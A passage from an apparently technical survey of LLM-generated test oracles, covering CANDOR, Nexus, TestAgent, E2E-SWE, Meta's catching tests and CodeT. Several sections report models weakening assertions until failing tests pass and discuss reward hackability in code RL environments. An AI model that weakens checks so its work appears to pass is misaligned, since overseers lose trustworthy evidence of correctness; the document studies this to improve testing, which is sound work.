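Discussion accounts for most of the gain on HumanEval but doesn't help on LiveCodeBench, where execution helps instead. A likely reason is that a contest problem can require a long calculation for a single input. Several models can easily make mistakes when they work through it in text, while a correct program computes the right answer.

The repair loop changes the expected value but never the program, so a faulty program can cause it to replace a correct value with an incorrect one. CANDOR's panel was meant to prevent this kind of fault copying, but here the fault comes from a program that Nexus wrote itself. The accuracy figures suggest that the loop helps more often than it harms. Sampling many programs and checking how far they agree would give stronger evidence than relying on one.

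Nexus also shows that errors on HumanEval cluster in a minority of tasks. Each task had 20 inputs. If errors were independent, a 93.7% chance of getting each value right would mean that all 20 were right on only 27% of tasks, but the actual figure was 66%. A third of these easy tasks would still have at least one invalid test. On LiveCodeBench, only 17% of tasks had all 20 values correct.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether better expected values help a model repair faulty programs. On HumanEval, 35% of programs were correct after one repair with feedback from CANDOR's tests, compared with 69% with feedback from Nexus's. HumanEval was an outlier, as the difference was less than 7 points on each of the other six benchmarks.

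CANDOR did badly in this study with some weaker models. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered the share of correct values on HumanEval from 45.6% to 18.8%. The comparison seems to have used one model for every role, whereas Xu and colleagues paired a reasoning model with an ordinary one, so the panel discussion may not have caused the drop. The result still suggests that adding agents can reduce accuracy when the model can't perform its roles reliably.

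### Repairs that weaken a test

The easiest way to make a failing test pass is often to make it check less. Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, give the example of a test that adds one connection to a connection manager. The model first asserted that the manager held one connection under the name "default", which failed because the connection was stored under another name. After seeing the error, the model asserted that there were more than zero connections under "default", which failed too. It then asserted only that the manager existed. This passed, but it would pass even if adding connections didn't work at all.

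To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues removed an assertion from each of 500 human-written tests for 38 Java projects and had models fill it in. They treated the current code as correct. With GPT-5-mini, a single prompt produced a passing assertion in 61.4% of cases. ChatAssert, this time with its repair loop that reruns and revises failing assertions, raised the rate to 73.2%.

The comparison of strength used only the 183 tests that every LLM-based method passed. Within the behaviour each test exercised, assertions from the single prompt killed 91.7% as many mutants as the human-written ones, and ChatAssert's killed 86.3%. An assertion that checks nothing scores 41.9%, because some mutants crash the test before it reaches the assertion, so the gap is larger than it looks. Assertions that passed only after several repairs were also weaker than those that passed early.

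Li and colleagues' own system, DCAware, avoids the loop. It gives the model a condensed view of the relevant code and lets it look up values in the running program, and the model then writes the assertion once. With GPT-5-mini, 88.2% of its assertions passed, and they were slightly stronger than those from the single prompt. But this works only because the current code counts as correct, and in CANDOR's example the running program would give 27.

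CANDOR's panel is poorly suited to catching weak assertions, because its task is to decide whether an assertion is correct, and a weak assertion such as "the manager exists" is correct. The measure of oracle correctness also misses this weakness, since it scores a vague assertion as highly as a precise one. Nexus is less likely to weaken assertions in this way, because it has to supply a specific output for each input.

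### A reviewer that sees surviving mutants

Surviving mutants can reveal such weak assertions. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced TestAgent, which has a reviewer agent that uses this information. A planner first summarizes the function and lists what to test, and a generator writes and runs the tests. The reviewer then sees the function, the list and the tests, along with reports on their execution, coverage and mutation score.

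The reviewer can accept each test, discard it, send it back with suggestions (for example, to strengthen an assertion), or add new items to the list for the other agents to work on. It adds items when the list has left something out, such as an untested error path or the behaviour that a surviving mutant changes.

On six open-source Java projects with GPT-4o, removing the reviewer lowered the mutation score from 83.7% to 77.6% and line coverage from 92.3% to 88.5%. Access to the right context mattered more, as the mutation score fell to 66.1% without a map of how the project's classes and methods depend on each other. These figures come from a single run of each version.

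The reviewer's measurements are much less useful for finding wrong expected values. A test that expects 27 from the faulty function above runs without errors, covers the code and can kill mutants, so the reports give no reason to reject it. The reviewer also checks whether a test matches the planner's list, but the planner derives that list from the same code.

TestAgent has a separate way to keep tests that contradict the code. When a test fails, the generator classifies either the test or the program as more likely to be at fault. If it selects the program, three models from different developers examine the failure, and TestAgent keeps the test as evidence of a bug only if all three agree. This produced 167 suspected bugs in the six projects, and two authors confirmed 154 (92%).

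About 70% of the confirmed bugs involved poor handling of invalid or exceptional inputs, and only 19% involved a function failing to do its ordinary job. Whether a crash on an invalid input is a bug depends on what the developers intended, so the projects' maintainers might not have agreed with every verdict. One of the three models attributed 46% of the failures to the program, while the other two attributed 21% and 24% to it. Requiring all three to agree probably reduces false alarms, but Zhang and colleagues report only how many of the accepted failures were real bugs, so it is unclear how many real bugs the rule discarded.

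## Reviewing and revising hidden tests in rounds: E2E-SWE

TestAgent's reviewer sees the same code that the tests came from, so it is unlikely to notice a wrong expected value. Ding, Bi and colleagues at Meta (2026) instead showed each reviewer only part of the material when they prepared the 186 tasks in *E2E-SWE*, which cover 11 programming languages. In each task, a coding agent gets a written specification and an empty folder, and has to build a complete program or library that installs and runs on a clean machine. Hidden tests grade the result, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every test.

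The median task has 38 hidden tests, so even a small share of invalid tests would spoil many tasks. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 5, completed 67.7% of the tasks and the weakest completed 11.7%. These scores are meaningful only if the models' own errors caused most of the failures.

### Tests first, specification second

Each task starts from a real GitHub repository. The repositories have a median of about 7,400 lines of code. A language model generates most of the tests and drafts the specification. A software engineer reviews the drafts, points out gaps and makes the design decisions. The model and engineer don't reuse the repository's own tests, because those may call private helper functions that a different but correct program wouldn't have. The new tests use only public interfaces and check only behaviour that a user could observe.

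The engineer and the model write the specification after the tests. Every behaviour in it must have a test, and every tested behaviour must appear in it or follow from a standard convention. If a test depends on a choice that the specification leaves open, they either state the choice in the specification or relax the test to accept any reasonable choice.

A drawback of this order is that any feature the writers forget will be missing from both the tests and the specification, so the two will still match.

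### Two reviewers with restricted views

After the hidden tests are written, an automated loop reviews and revises them. In an invented example, a small library turns 65 seconds into the text "1m 5s" and can also turn such text back into a number. The writers have tested only the first function, and the specification requires only that the output be easy to read.

The Test Quality reviewer sees the tests and the repository but not the specification. It checks whether the tests cover the main features, whether their assertions are substantive, and whether they would accept a program with a different internal design. Here it should notice that nothing tests the conversion back to a number. If it also had the specification, it might check only for the features listed there, all of which have tests, and miss this gap.

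The Spec Fairness reviewer sees the specification and the tests but not the repository, and checks that each asserted behaviour is either documented or conventional. A test that requires exactly "1m 5s" should fail this check, because the specification never mentions that format and "1 min 5 sec" is also easy to read. The coding agent also has to work without the repository. A reviewer that had read the code would know the intended format and could easily miss the omission.

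These explanations are plausible, but Ding and colleagues don't compare their reviewers with ones that see everything, so we don't know how much the restrictions help.

A revision agent then edits the specification or the tests. In the example, it could add the format to the specification or make the test more lenient. It could also satisfy the Spec Fairness reviewer by deleting the assertion, but the Test Quality reviewer should then object that nothing checks the output. Adding details to the specification also has a drawback, since stating every expected value leaves the coding agent less to work out.

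### Learning from failed attempts

Both of these reviewers work only by reading. In the next stage, coding agents attempt each task, and another reviewer examines every test failure to decide whether the program breaks a stated requirement or the test rejects a program that meets the specification. In the second case, the cause might be a vague requirement, an overly strict assertion or a flaky test (one that can give different results on the same program).

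An attempt can expose a fault that is hard to spot by reading, because it shows the reviewer how else someone might interpret the specification. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reviewing attempts adds, using 731 tasks in which an agent has to change an existing repository. People wrote the tests for these tasks. In the first audit, an agent compared the instructions with the tests and the reference solution without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. A second audit used failed attempts from four agent setups and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

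One of the faulty tasks involved listing the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the program had to use the name of its folder instead. Two of the agent setups did so and returned "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference solution removes the ".app" extension, a step the instructions never mentioned.

Reviewing failures can't reveal an unfair test if every agent happens to make the choice the test requires, because nothing fails. It also can't reveal false accepts, because it excludes the attempts that passed. At this stage, the revision agent therefore receives reports of tests that are too strict or specifications that are too vague, but not of tests that are too weak. Only the Test Quality review pushes toward stronger tests.

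### What Ding and colleagues measured

Ding and colleagues say that the loop runs for multiple rounds, but they don't say how many or what makes it stop. They also don't report how many tests or specifications the revision agent changed. They don't compare the tasks before and after the loop, so they haven't measured whether the loop improved them.

E2E-SWE audited its finished tasks by taking one attempt at every task from each of four models, 744 attempts in all, and having Claude Opus 5 judge the failures. In 29 attempts (3.9%), the judge attributed at least one failure to the task. Ignoring those failures would turn 16 attempts (2.2%) into successes. The other 13 would still fail because of errors the judge attributed to the model.

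Attempts that passed had no failures to judge, so including them lowers these percentages. Based on the four models' average scores, about half of the 744 attempts failed, so the judge attributed the failure to the task in roughly 8% of failed attempts.

Ding and colleagues warn that the judge may wrongly blame a task when a requirement follows from several separate passages of the specification. It could also make the opposite mistake and blame the model for a faulty test. The judge, Opus 5, was also one of the four models being judged, and it may well have read an ambiguous sentence the same way in both roles.

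A more basic problem is that this audit follows the same procedure as the loop. The revision agent had already repaired the faults that this kind of review can find, so a low rate is unsurprising. The audit would also tend to miss the same faults that the loop missed.

The other evidence is a comparison with NL2Repo-Bench, an earlier benchmark with similar tasks that uses each repository's original tests. All 13 models scored lower on it than on E2E-SWE, with Opus 5 at 22.1%, even though its repositories are smaller. Ding and colleagues suggest that vague requirements and overly strict tests make many of its tasks practically impossible. They may be right, but the benchmarks differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what the review loop contributed. Writing tests from scratch could account for most of the difference in scores.

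### Telling the judge that it is wrong

WildAWM, a pipeline described in *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has clearer limits on revision and an unusual test of its judge. It generates simulated personal computers and tasks for training agents to use them. One task is to choose a surge protector based on several documents and add it to an online shopping cart. A model writes scripts that check whether the agent succeeded by inspecting the computer's files and databases afterwards. These scripts can go wrong in the same two ways as unit tests of code.

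Agents attempt each task six times, three with a hint and three without. Three judgments must agree on every attempt: the script's result, the verdict of a model that reads the evidence, and the verdict of an agent that inspects the computer before and after. The script must also fail on the untouched computer, and at least one attempt must succeed. If all three attempts without a hint succeed, the task is too easy and goes back for revision.

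A rejected candidate gets up to two fixes. This limit seems to apply to each stage rather than to the whole process, because accepted tasks averaged 2.5 rounds of revision. The pipeline accepted 53% of candidates. The most common reasons for a fix were that no attempt had succeeded (1.16 fixes per task) and that the judgments conflicted (1.09).

The last check deals with sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with what they are told. This matters because the judge's feedback determines how the scripts change. The judge agent starts afresh and assesses an attempt without knowing the earlier verdict. If the new verdict differs, the script or its grading criteria are probably faulty. The pipeline then tells the judge that an independent audit supports the opposite verdict, although no such audit took place, and lets it investigate again and edit the scripts.

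The candidate passes if the judge defends the original verdict with specific evidence, such as a file or a database row. If the judge changes the scripts, the pipeline undoes the edit and the candidate fails. If the judge replies that the script was right but a judge could have been misled, the case goes to review.

This check measures whether a verdict is stable, not whether it is correct. A judge that has misread a database can cite the same wrong row twice. The candidate would also fail if the judge was right to edit the scripts. That does little harm, because a failed candidate goes to a repair agent, which can change the scripts and the grading criteria but not the task.

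The check rarely led to changes, averaging 0.18 fixes per task. To test whether it helped, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on tasks from the full pipeline and, separately, on tasks from a version without the check. The average score on four benchmarks was 31.9% with the check and 27.9% without it. But on one of the four, the model did better without it (24.1% against 17.2%), so this is fairly weak evidence that the check helps.

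Wang and colleagues also compared the scripts' verdicts on 100 attempts with the majority verdict of agents running three models, and found 95% agreement. One of those models, GLM-5.2, had also written the scripts and served as the judge while the pipeline was creating the tasks. No person labeled the attempts, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the scripts and the model judges are both wrong.

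### Ten tests and no separate reviewer

*Harness Pro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessPro, a system that improves an agent's *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. HarnessPro creates several versions of the harness and uses generated tests and running cost to decide which to keep. It has no separate reviewer and no access to official tests or correct solutions during this process.

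For each task, one agent reads the public description and files, along with a first attempt made with the original harness. It writes exactly ten tests, runs them on that attempt and reviews them itself. Because the agent could adjust the tests until the attempt passes, its instructions forbid it to take expected values from the attempt. It may repair a test only if it can show from public evidence that the test is faulty, and it must log each repair.

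The agent can finish while some of its tests still fail, as long as they have all run without a technical fault. This removes the pressure to weaken assertions so that tests pass, which Li and colleagues observed. But the agent that wrote the tests also decides whether they are faulty, so it may repeat its own misreadings.

Pan and colleagues checked the generated tests against official results on training tasks from SWE-Bench Pro (the original version of the benchmark that Dan and colleagues revised) and Terminal-Bench 2 (a benchmark of command-line tasks). The generated tests caught 83.3% of the attempts that failed the official tests, while a language model that judged the attempts directly caught 41.7%.

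This preliminary experiment used only ten training tasks per benchmark. The percentages are consistent with 10 and 5 out of just 12 failures. They also leave out false rejects.

Harnesses produced without the test-writing agent scored 3.4 to 10 percentage points lower on separate tasks with official tests, depending on the benchmark and version. The generated tests were evidently good enough to help pick better harnesses. Ranking harnesses is easier than grading a single program correctly, because a test that every program fails doesn't affect the ranking.

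### When the judge is satisfied

When a loop runs until a judge has no more objections, the revisions may have removed all the faults or only those the judge can detect. The judge's final report would look the same in both cases.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 went through a similar process. An automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks. Engineers revised them and reran the audit on each batch until about 700 tasks passed. Two later audits, which compared the documents and examined failed attempts, then flagged 200 tasks. After engineers reviewed every flag, 68 of these tasks were edited, 43 were left unchanged and 89 were removed. The later audits looked for some additional kinds of fault, so some of what they found may have been outside the first audit's scope, but passing the first audit clearly didn't mean that a task was sound.

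A judge's approval can be even less reliable for a newly written test. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied bug-fixing tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch. A model wrote additional tests to catch the wrong patch, and a judge decided whether they would. The judge's decision is easy to check by running the tests, because a useful test passes on the reference solution and fails on the wrong patch.

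Of the new tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 61.9% failed on it. When the judge worked alone, it reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Across four versions of the procedure, Rajan could check 61 of the judge's approvals, and 31 were right. In the three versions that first ran each test on the reference solution, 26 of 42 were right. The other 16 tests passed on both patches and so didn't detect a fault. The sample is small, and current models may do better than Claude Sonnet 4, the old model that wrote the tests. Rajan advises relying on test runs wherever they can settle the question, and that advice doesn't depend on the model.

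The same problem arises when an agent revises a program to satisfy fixed tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an experiment in which two model configurations repeatedly revised bug fixes using generated tests. Of the fixes that finally passed those tests, 25.5% from one configuration and 35.9% from the other failed the benchmark's own evaluation.

One safeguard is human review. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how agents collect evidence and propose repairs for Terminal-Bench, and human maintainers review them. Dan and colleagues went further and tested the repairs. Whenever an engineer edited an instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a program from the new text. They accepted the edit only if that program passed the hidden tests. They also refused to change a test to fit an instruction,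 and discarded most tasks whose tests were at fault. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

A program written this way is good evidence against false rejects, although one program can't represent every correct solution. It provides no evidence about false accepts, because that requires running the tests on programs known to be wrong.

Ding and colleagues could test their loop on finished programs it had never used, both correct and incorrect, with people deciding which ones meet the specification. They could then compare how the tests from before and after the loop judge these programs. Since the loop also changes the specification, each version would need programs written from its own text. If the loop works as intended, the later tests should reject fewer correct programs without accepting more incorrect ones. If it mainly satisfies the reviewers, a likely result is that the later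 tests reject fewer correct programs but accept more incorrect ones, because making a test more lenient is one of the easiest ways to answer a complaint that it is unfair.

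## Deciding which test failures are real bugs: Meta's catching tests

A test can fail because the code is wrong or because the test is. Reviewers in the systems above mostly look for faults in the tests, while Meta runs a system that looks for faults in the code. When an engineer submits a risky change to an existing program, language models write tests meant to fail on it. A failure may reveal a bug, but often the engineer meant to change the behaviour and the test checks for the old behaviour. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how LLM judges, fixed rules and people sort the real bugs from the false alarms.

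### Tests that are meant to fail

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes hardening tests from catching tests. A *hardening test* passes on the current code and joins the project's test suite to guard against later mistakes. A *catching test* fails on a proposed change and reveals a bug before the change goes live. Most generators produce only hardening tests, which can't expose a bug in the current code because they must pass on it. Harman and colleagues call this the "Regression Only Trap".

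Waiting for the project to change doesn't help much either. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 cases in which a generated test enforced an inserted fault, and ran the tests on later versions of the same projects. In 83–91% of cases, the test still accepted the fault at the end of the period, and almost none ever detected it.

Meta's catching tests take their expected values from the *parent*, the version of the code just before the change. Suppose (this example is invented) that a shop ships orders of $50 or more for free, and members never pay for shipping. An engineer wants to raise the threshold to $60 and accidentally deletes the rule for members:

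```python
# parent
def shipping(total, member):
    return 0 if member or total >= 50 else 5

# proposed change
def shipping(total, member):
    return 0 if total >= 60 else 5
```

Two tests pass on the parent and fail on the change. One expects free shipping on a non-member's $55 order, a benefit the engineer meant to remove. The other expects free shipping on a member's $20 order, and its failure reveals a bug. Becker and colleagues call both failures *weak catches*, but only the second is a *strong catch*, meaning that the test fails and should fail.

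They call the failure on the $55 order a "false positive", meaning a false reject, or false alarm.

Because every test must pass on the parent, the method can find only regressions, where something that used to work has stopped working. It can't find a bug in a completely new feature, which has no old behaviour to compare with.

Generating many tests for every change would take a lot of compute, so a model trained on past changes picks the riskiest changes from the previous day, and the system generates tests for them overnight. That is often soon enough, because Harman and colleagues put the typical wait for a human reviewer's first response at about eight hours. The catching tests are never added to the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them, as Meta (2026) points out in a blog post.

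### Treating the change as a bug, or guessing what it was for

Meta uses two methods to write the tests. The simpler one, "dodgy diff", treats the proposed change (a "diff" at Meta) as a mutant of the parent, and a model writes tests that pass on the parent and fail on the change. This method doesn't consider what the engineer intended, so in the shop example, a test using either the $55 order or the member's order would meet its criterion.

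The intent-aware method first infers the purpose of the change from the code, the title and the engineer's summary. A model lists ways an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong, and the system turns each risk into a mutant of the parent. For the shop, one risk might be that members lose their free shipping, and the mutant would be the old function without the rule for members. A model writes a test that passes on the parent and fails on the mutant. The system then runs the test on the real change, and a failure is a weak catch.

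The engineer may not have made any of the mistakes on the list, so the method relies on the "coupling hypothesis", the idea that tests that catch simple inserted faults also tend to catch real ones.

Becker and colleagues compared both methods with Meta's existing generators of hardening tests, which use no information about the change. They applied two of these, TestGen-LLM and ACH, to the parent and checked whether the resulting tests failed on the change. They also counted "coincidental" catches, where a test that ACH wrote to pass on the new code failed on it and passed on the parent.

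| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidental | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | not available |
| TestGen-LLM, no coverage requirement | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| TestGen-LLM, must add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | not available |
| ACH, must kill a mutant | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

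The six rows add up to 22,126 tests and 231 weak catches. Becker and colleagues summarize the result as about four times as many weak catches as the hardening methods produced. That ratio fits a comparison with the stricter hardening methods, which produced weak catches in 0.8–0.9% of tests. Dodgy diff did only slightly better than TestGen-LLM without its coverage requirement, so using information about what had changed added little until the system also took into account the reason for the change.

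InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) presents this ratio as an increase in bugs detected, but the table counts candidates, most of which are false alarms.

In a month of production, 91% of 8,797 tests from the two methods passed on the changed code and so caught nothing. Becker and colleagues suggest keeping such tests as hardening tests, though these tests could lock in any fault that the parent version already had.

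### Three judges and a list of patterns

A weak catch goes to several LLM judges, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge gets the test's code, its result (with the error message and execution trace), the code change and the inferred intention, and decides whether the failure shows an unexpected bug.

The judges have no independent specification, so the oracle problem remains. They all rely on a model's guess at the intention, so if that guess is wrong, they all start from the same mistake.

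The system uses the judges to produce two scores, each ranging from −1 (a false alarm) to 1 (a real bug). For one, it asks Llama whether the failure is unexpected and converts the probability of the first word of the answer, yes or no, into the score. A confident yes scores near 1 and a confident no near −1. Llama was the only model for which Meta could obtain these probabilities.

For the other score, each judge rates the likelihood of a bug as High, Medium or Low, which count as 1, 0 and −1, and the system takes the median. If three judges answer High, High and Low, the score is 1, whereas the mean would be 0.33. Becker and colleagues prefer the median because the ratings give only an order, and the step from Low to Medium may not equal the step from Medium to High. Each judge also writes a short explanation, and human reviewers see all the explanations side by side.

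RubFake, a rule-based assessor, instead searches the test, the change and the execution log for patterns that engineers found while reviewing 600 weak catches by hand. One sign of a false alarm is a test that requires the code to call a function an exact number of times, since a correct program could be organized differently. Another is a broken *mock*, a stand-in for a part of the system that the test doesn't run.

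RubFake also checks for signs of real bugs. One is a value that flips from true to false when nobody edited the expression that defines it. Another is any difference in behaviour after a *refactoring*, which should reorganize code without altering what it does. This second sign depends on the intention behind the change, because the same difference would be unremarkable in a change meant to add a feature.

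The rules can establish that a pattern is present, but deciding whether it points to a bug still takes judgment. RubFake's score depends on the likelihood of a bug, but it also favours cases that an engineer could dismiss quickly if the alarm were false. An engineer can answer "This used to be true and is now false, did you expect that?" in seconds, while a question about the order of items in a large data structure takes far longer.

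### Forty-one questions to engineers

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team sent short chat messages to 41 engineers about weak catches. Each message described the difference in behaviour and asked whether it was intended. Eight engineers (19.5%) confirmed a bug. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%.

Four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures in production, according to a detailed analysis of each. Two others led engineers to add protective code, and in the last two cases the engineers who wrote the changes abandoned them. Half is a high share, since Becker and colleagues estimate that only 5–20% of bugs are normally serious. Targeting risky changes may explain the difference, but eight bugs are too few to be sure.

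People decided which weak catches to raise with an engineer, so the 19.5% hit rate depends on their choices as much as on the system and doesn't measure how good the judges are. The share of real bugs among all weak catches is presumably much lower.

### What 98% precision is worth when bugs are rare

The judges helped mainly by reducing the number of candidates that people had to review. The team cut that number by about 70% by discarding those with the lowest scores. On 600 weak catches, over 98% of the candidates that the judges marked as false alarms really were.

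Becker and colleagues warn against giving the 98% much weight. Almost all candidates are false alarms, so a program that labeled every candidate a false alarm would score about as well. In a hypothetical set of 600 candidates with 12 real bugs and 588 false alarms, that program would be right 98% of the time.

| Filter | Discarded | Bugs lost | False alarms among the discarded | Bugs among the rest |
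|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards everything | 600 | 12 | 98.0% | none left |
| Discards 70% at random | 420 | about 8 | 98.1% | about 4 of 180 |
| Discards 70%, all false alarms | 420 | 0 | 100% | 12 of 180 |

The random filter also saves 70% of the work with over 98% precision, but it throws away two thirds of the bugs. A useful filter differs from it mainly in losing fewer bugs. Becker and colleagues believe their filter lost none, but the engineers' review of the 600 candidates was informal and wasn't designed to measure this.

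Rare bugs also limit how trustworthy an alarm can be. Suppose that a judge flags 60% of the real bugs in the invented count and only 5% of the false alarms. The share of flagged candidates that are real bugs is then

$$\frac{0.60 \times 12}{0.60 \times 12 + 0.05 \times 588} \approx 0.20.$$

This judge recognizes 95% of false alarms, yet four out of five of its alerts are wrong. A hit rate like Meta's could therefore come from quite a good judge, or from a poor judge and careful people. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

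### Accepted and rejected changes

To get a sample larger than 41, Becker and colleagues compared the scores with what happened to each change. They labeled a change "good" if engineers had accepted or merged it, and "bad" if its author had abandoned it or planned further edits, a reviewer had asked for revisions, or someone had later reverted it. If the assessors work, their scores should indicate more real bugs among the bad changes.

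Adding up the published figures for each status gives the following shares of weak catches that each assessor scored above 0 (a likely bug).

| Assessor | Accepted changes | Rejected changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's yes-or-no score | 43% | 57% |
| Median of the judges' ratings | 9% | 22% |
| Rules (RubFake) | 8% | 16% |

All three scores differ between the groups in the expected direction, but Llama's barely separates them. Llama flagged 43% of the cases on accepted changes as suspected bugs, which seems too high when almost all of those cases are false alarms.

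The evidence comes mostly from tests generated with the dodgy diff method. For these tests, all three assessors reported likely bugs significantly more often in rejected changes, and both LLM-based scores reported false alarms more often in accepted ones. The researchers shuffled the labels 100,000 times to see whether chance could explain these differences. No shuffle produced a difference as large as the two biggest, which both came from the LLM-based scores. For the intent-aware tests, only one of the six comparisons was significant, even though the samples were similar in size. The assessors may add less when a test already targets a plausible risk.

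The assessors also showed very little agreement with one another. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two LLM-based scores had a kappa of 0.20 for identifying false alarms and 0.12 for identifying real bugs. Kappa between either score and the rules was about zero.

Becker and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that the assessors detect different things and work best together. That is possible, particularly since RubFake also factors in how easily an engineer could dismiss the alarm. Some of the disagreement between the LLM-based scores must come from different thresholds, as Llama flags suspected bugs several times as often as the panel does. But agreement would also be low if some of the scores were mostly noise, and the modest differences in the table don't rule that out for every assessor.

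The labels are a rough guide. They apply to a whole change, while an assessor judges one test failure, and an accepted change can contain a bug that nobody has noticed. Of the 106 rejected changes in the main comparison, 77 were abandoned, and an engineer can abandon a change because the project moved on or someone else did the work first.

Some changes are also accepted without a person's judgment. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and automatically merged over 331,000 of them. RADAR handles low-risk changes and the catching tests target high-risk ones, so the overlap may be small. But acceptance will become a weaker label as automated review spreads.

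### Tests against verified bugs

Better evidence on this kind of judgment requires changes that researchers know to be good or bad. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, collected 154 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) from Python projects. Developers had confirmed that 77 caused regressions, and two annotators checked the other 77.

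The researchers' own system, ORION, resembles Meta's intent-aware method, but before writing any tests it lists which behaviours should stay the same and which should change. One pull request for the video downloader yt-dlp was meant to skip dead video links in Patreon posts by checking each link first. The check couldn't handle the links' special format, so it also rejected working ones. ORION had listed "posts with working videos should still download" as a behaviour to preserve, and its test for this passed before the change and failed afterwards.

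ORION's best *F1 score* on the full benchmark was 0.61, higher than the other methods' scores, including 0.52 for the coding agent Claude Code. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged changes that contain a regression) with recall (the share of regressions that the system flags). However, half of the pull requests in the benchmark contain a regression, so a program that flagged every pull request would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. ORION's alerts may well be more useful than that program's, but we can't tell from the F1 score alone.

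ORION produced nine reproducible bug candidates from 1,459 recently merged pull requests, and maintainers confirmed eight of them. That hit rate is far better than Meta's, but ORION produced only about one candidate per 160 pull requests. The number of regressions it missed is unknown.

*DiffTestGen* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its tests revealed differences in behaviour in 70 pull requests where the competing tools had found none. An LLM classifier, which saw up to five tests per pull request, flagged seven of these as possible regressions. The researchers inspected the seven by hand and found that five were real regressions. Most of the other differences were probably intended, but this count leaves out any regression that the classifier mistook for an intended change.

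### A useful alarm and a harmful reward

*Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) reports that catching tests are now part of Meta's regular infrastructure. It contrasts them with LLM code review, in which a model reads a change and comments on it. A catching test runs the code to demonstrate a concrete difference in behaviour, though judges and people still decide whether that difference matters. Meta has kept the human review and is trying to reduce how much is needed.

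A hit rate of 19.5% is workable here because engineers told the team that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. At five minutes each, dismissing all 33 would have taken under three hours, and the tests caught eight bugs, four of them serious. This estimate excludes computing costs and the time people spent screening candidates. Engineers also get the question while the change is still fresh in their minds, and they see the test code only if the behaviour surprises them.

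Using the same failures as a reward signal would be harmful because no engineer would dismiss the false alarms. If the 41 changes had been a model's attempts at a task, a reward of 0 for each failure would have given 0 to 33 changes that did what their authors intended. The share of false alarms would probably have been higher if people hadn't chosen the 41.

The errors would also train the model to leave code unchanged. Every catching test passes on the parent, so a model that changes nothing passes all of them. Suppose six of eight attempts at the shipping task raise the threshold correctly and two change nothing. The test for the $55 order gives the six correct attempts a reward of 0 and the other two a reward of 1. GRPO would then make the model less likely to raise the threshold and more likely to change nothing.

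Adding a valid test for the new threshold wouldn't fix this under an all-or-nothing reward. The idle attempts would fail the new test and the correct ones would still fail the old one, so all eight rewards would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the task. The test for the member's order would be safe to use, since members should keep their free shipping whatever the threshold is. But a program that only compares the code before and after the change can't distinguish that test from the old threshold test, and Meta needed an engineer's answer to tell such cases apart.

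## Ranking programs with unverified tests: from CodeT to ACES

Meta could ask an engineer whether a failing test had found a bug, but often there is nobody to ask. A model has written many attempts at a program and many tests, with mistakes in both. A developer can run every program on every test and record the passes and failures in a table, but doesn't know which programs or tests are correct.

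Choosing well among many generated programs matters because a model that usually fails a task may still solve it once in a hundred attempts. In 2022, a small version of OpenAI's Codex solved 33.5% of the HumanEval exercises with one attempt and 77.4% with at least one of 100 attempts. Language models wrote all the tests used by the methods below. Unless stated otherwise, the researchers used the benchmarks' official tests only to grade the chosen program.

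An invented example with four programs and four tests will serve for all of these methods. Test 4 has a wrong expected value.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| B (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| C (wrong) | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| D (wrong) | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The methods work from the passes and failures alone, without the labels in brackets.

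### CodeT: groups that pass the same tests

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model to write the programs and the tests, sampling the two separately from the problem description. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. In the example, A and B form a group that scores 2 × 3 = 6, while C scores 2 and D scores 1, so CodeT picks A or B.

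The score is based on the idea that wrong programs should rarely agree by chance, because there are many ways to get a program wrong. In practice, Chen and colleagues use the square root of the number of programs, because they consider passing more tests to be better evidence than agreeing with more programs.

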